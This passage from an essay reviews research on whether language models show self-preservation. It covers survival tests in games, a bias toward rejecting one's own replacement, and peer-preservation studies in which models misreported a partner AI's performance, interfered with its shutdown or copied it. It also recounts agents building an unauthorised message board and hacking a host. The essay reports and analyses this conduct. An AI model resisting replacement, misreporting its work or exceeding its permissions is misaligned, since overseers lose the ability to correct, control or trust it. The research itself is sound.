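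Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's original behaviour may therefore reflect a genuine survival instinct. But the sentence did not make the model itself any safer, since a character's death removes the character from the grid and leaves the model unchanged. A sentence that changes only the kind of scene seems more likely to affect imitation than to affect a final goal. The samples also look small, since the reported rates are all multiples of a sixth. If each rate comes from six trials, chance alone would produce a difference as large as GPT-4o's in about 8 per cent of such comparisons.

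In another test, the researchers told each model to collect treasure within 20 steps. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models always complied. When the only path crossed poison that would soon kill the character, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied a third of the time, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time.

This comes close to the case where success requires the agent's own deletion, but a character that dies on the way can't collect any treasure. A model whose only goal was the treasure might therefore have avoided the poison too. To rule out survival as a means to the treasure, the researchers could have guaranteed that the character would reach it just before dying. The three models that always crossed the poison are easier to interpret, because they put the task before their characters' survival. This is evidence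 against survival as the final goal of every agent, but only if the character's survival counts as the model's own. Otherwise, the attacks aren't evidence for that view either.

Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to human writing, which contains a lot of advice about staying alive. They say it is still unclear whether the models have formed real goals or are reproducing patterns.

### Choosing between oneself and a better model

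Researchers can also ask a model whether its owners should replace it. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, gave 23 models 1,000 descriptions of possible software upgrades. Each model judged every upgrade twice, once as the system in use and once as the candidate to replace it. Suppose the current system scores 80 on a set of tests and the candidate scores 82. A model could reasonably recommend or reject an upgrade for two points, but its answer shouldn't depend on which role it has. The researchers counted how often a model rejected an upgrade as the current system but recommended the same upgrade as the candidate.

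Thirteen of the 23 models did this more than 40 per cent of the time. Grok-4-fast (without reasoning) had the highest rate, at 77.7 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at 3.5 per cent. A model that answered at random would show this pattern 25 per cent of the time and the opposite pattern just as often, but Migliarini and colleagues found the opposite pattern extremely rare. The bias was strongest when the candidate was less than two points better. Models in use then often warned of switching costs that nobody had mentioned, but dismissed the same costs when they were the candidate.

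This design rules out the explanation that the model favours its own survival as a means to providing the best service, because that goal would favour the same system in both roles. Doubt about the replacement doesn't explain the result either, since caution should produce the same doubts when the model is the candidate. Imitation of people fits the result well, because people who write job applications also argue for whoever they are supposed to be. As the candidate, the model isn't in operation yet, so it has nothing to preserve and is only recommending itself.

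Models that reasoned for longer showed less bias. Qwen3-30B's rate was 76.6 per cent in its ordinary version and 33.2 per cent in a version trained to reason first. If survival were a final goal, we might expect more reasoning to help the model pursue it. The simpler explanation is that reasoning made the model more consistent, though a clever model might have noticed the test and hidden its preference. The bias also weakened when the researchers described the successor as a continuation of the model. This fits an agent that wants to survive in a broad sense, but it also fits a character in a story about growing up.

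Researchers have also asked models directly about survival. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes 2023 questionnaires in which larger models more often gave answers in favor of keeping their goals. Models with more training on human ratings also gave answers that more strongly favored avoiding shutdown. According to the paper, a model's choice to keep running in the paper's own test does not show that the model has a survival motive.

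The wording of the options can make a model's choice impossible to interpret. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) asks models to choose either to follow laws and ethics or to "Preserve itself to solve the problem." A model that chooses the second option may want to survive or to solve the problem. The researchers also ask the model for thoughts to show users and for secret "true inner thoughts", which invites it to write about a deceptive character.

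*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) has a better design. A model can choose 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, but choosing 3 also leads to a shutdown, which the researchers describe as lasting anywhere from no time to the longest imaginable. The model gets its points even if it is shut down, so if it chooses 2 when the shutdown is long, it is giving up a point to avoid being off. In another version, choosing 3 leads to a period of human oversight instead. A model that avoided oversight as much as shutdown might just be avoiding anything that sounded like a penalty.

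### Models that protect others

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave eight models tasks that would lead to the shutdown of another AI. They told each model how well it had worked with the other AI in the past, but didn't ask it to protect that AI. All eight sometimes acted to protect it, for example by misreporting its performance, interfering with its shutdown or saving a copy of it. The models did this for uncooperative partners, but more often for cooperative ones, in up to 99 per cent of runs. They also protected themselves more when another AI was present.

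The wider version of the persistence thesis seems to explain the model's protection of its partner better than the alternatives do, since deleting a model destroys a large amount of structured information. Obedience to the task doesn't explain it, because protecting the partner interfered with the user's request. A desire for one's own survival doesn't explain it either. Valuing survival as a means to other goals might explain why a model would save a useful partner, but not a bad one.

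*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication, confirmed the general pattern in five models, though some rates differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. It then replaced the AI partner with a human employee whom the company would fire for a low score. Across four models, it found no significant difference between the protection of AIs and of humans. Firing someone doesn't destroy information, so a goal of preserving information would not explain why the models helped the human.

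Imitation of human loyalty would explain both cases. So would a learned tendency to avoid harming others, which is not one of the four explanations. According to Fortune (2026), Potter and colleagues suggested both possibilities, along with "something resembling AI solidarity". The replication makes solidarity among AIs less likely. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) notes that Potter and colleagues define peer-preservation by what the models do and don't claim that the models have social feelings.

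*Peer Preservation in LLMs* also mentions a real incident in which OpenAI's internal agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had built a message board without permission and took unauthorised actions to help one another. They might have done this only because it served a shared task, so we can't tell from the incident whether they valued one another's survival.

### Tests that remain

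In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues reviewed 19 studies and found the evidence on self-preservation weak in both directions. They judged the studies by whether they measured what they claimed to measure, covered enough of it, and would apply outside the laboratory. No study did well on the last criterion. The reviewers rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning there is some evidence for it but the studies have serious limitations. They covered only systems available up to mid-2025, and they point out that striking results attract more attention than null results, so their sample may overstate the evidence for dangerous behaviour.

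None of the experiments described here fully tests any of the four situations in the table. To test the finished task, researchers would need to add permanent deletion of the model and leave out any instruction about priority. To test replacement, they could give the model good evidence that its successor was competent, then compare its response to a successor that shared its goal with its response to one that didn't. If it resisted both equally, survival as a means to its goal would be hard to defend as the explanation. To test deletion, they could offer increasing benefits to the task in exchange for the model's deletion and record when it accepted. Each test would also need versions in which the model had to delete an unrelated program instead, to check that it didn't avoid deletion in general.

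None of these studies gave a model the option of saving useless information. Researchers could give a model a fixed budget of storage or time and let it choose between finishing its task slightly better and saving a unique but useless file. They could then replace the file with random data of the same size, or with a second copy of something already safe. The model's choices would show whether it favors preserving information at all, and which of the many possible measures of information best matches what it favors.

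To separate imitation from the other explanations, researchers could train two otherwise similar models, one on ordinary human writing and one on the same writing with passages about death, danger and rebellious machines removed. If only the first resisted shutdown, imitation would be a good explanation. If both resisted, but only when they had unfinished tasks, a better explanation would be that they sought survival as a means of finishing those tasks. Researchers could also train a goal into a model instead of stating it in the instructions, since a model may drop an instructed goal as soon as it gets a new one.

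In *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, Altman (2026) argues that an agent that values survival for its own sake and one that needs to survive to achieve another goal can behave identically in most environments. He proposes to tell them apart by training a separate program on records of each agent's behaviour and examining that program's statistical structure. The method correctly classified simple simulated agents whose goals he had chosen, with 30 of each type, but it wrongly flagged 40 per cent of a group of control agents that behaved in highly varied ways. It also couldn't separate two agents whose behaviour records were identical, and nobody yet knows whether it would work on a language model. A test of the agent's internal workings could in principle do better, if researchers knew what a final goal looked like there.

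Even with a full set of clear results, we could conclude little about all possible agents. One agent that knowingly accepted deletion for a small gain in its task would refute the claim that every agent already puts survival first. But a defender could reply, in the spirit of Freestone and Heylighen, that today's models aren't agents in the required sense. A defender who says this can't consistently count a model's resistance to deletion as evidence for the thesis. Even if every model tested resisted, that would not establish the thesis, because the next design might be different.

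The models also resemble each other too much to count as independent examples. Developers trained nearly all of them on much the same human writing and rewarded them for being helpful, and people chose which ones to keep. If they all valued survival, that might come from humans. AlphaZero learned chess without any human games, so it would make a more independent test, but it has no representation of being switched off.
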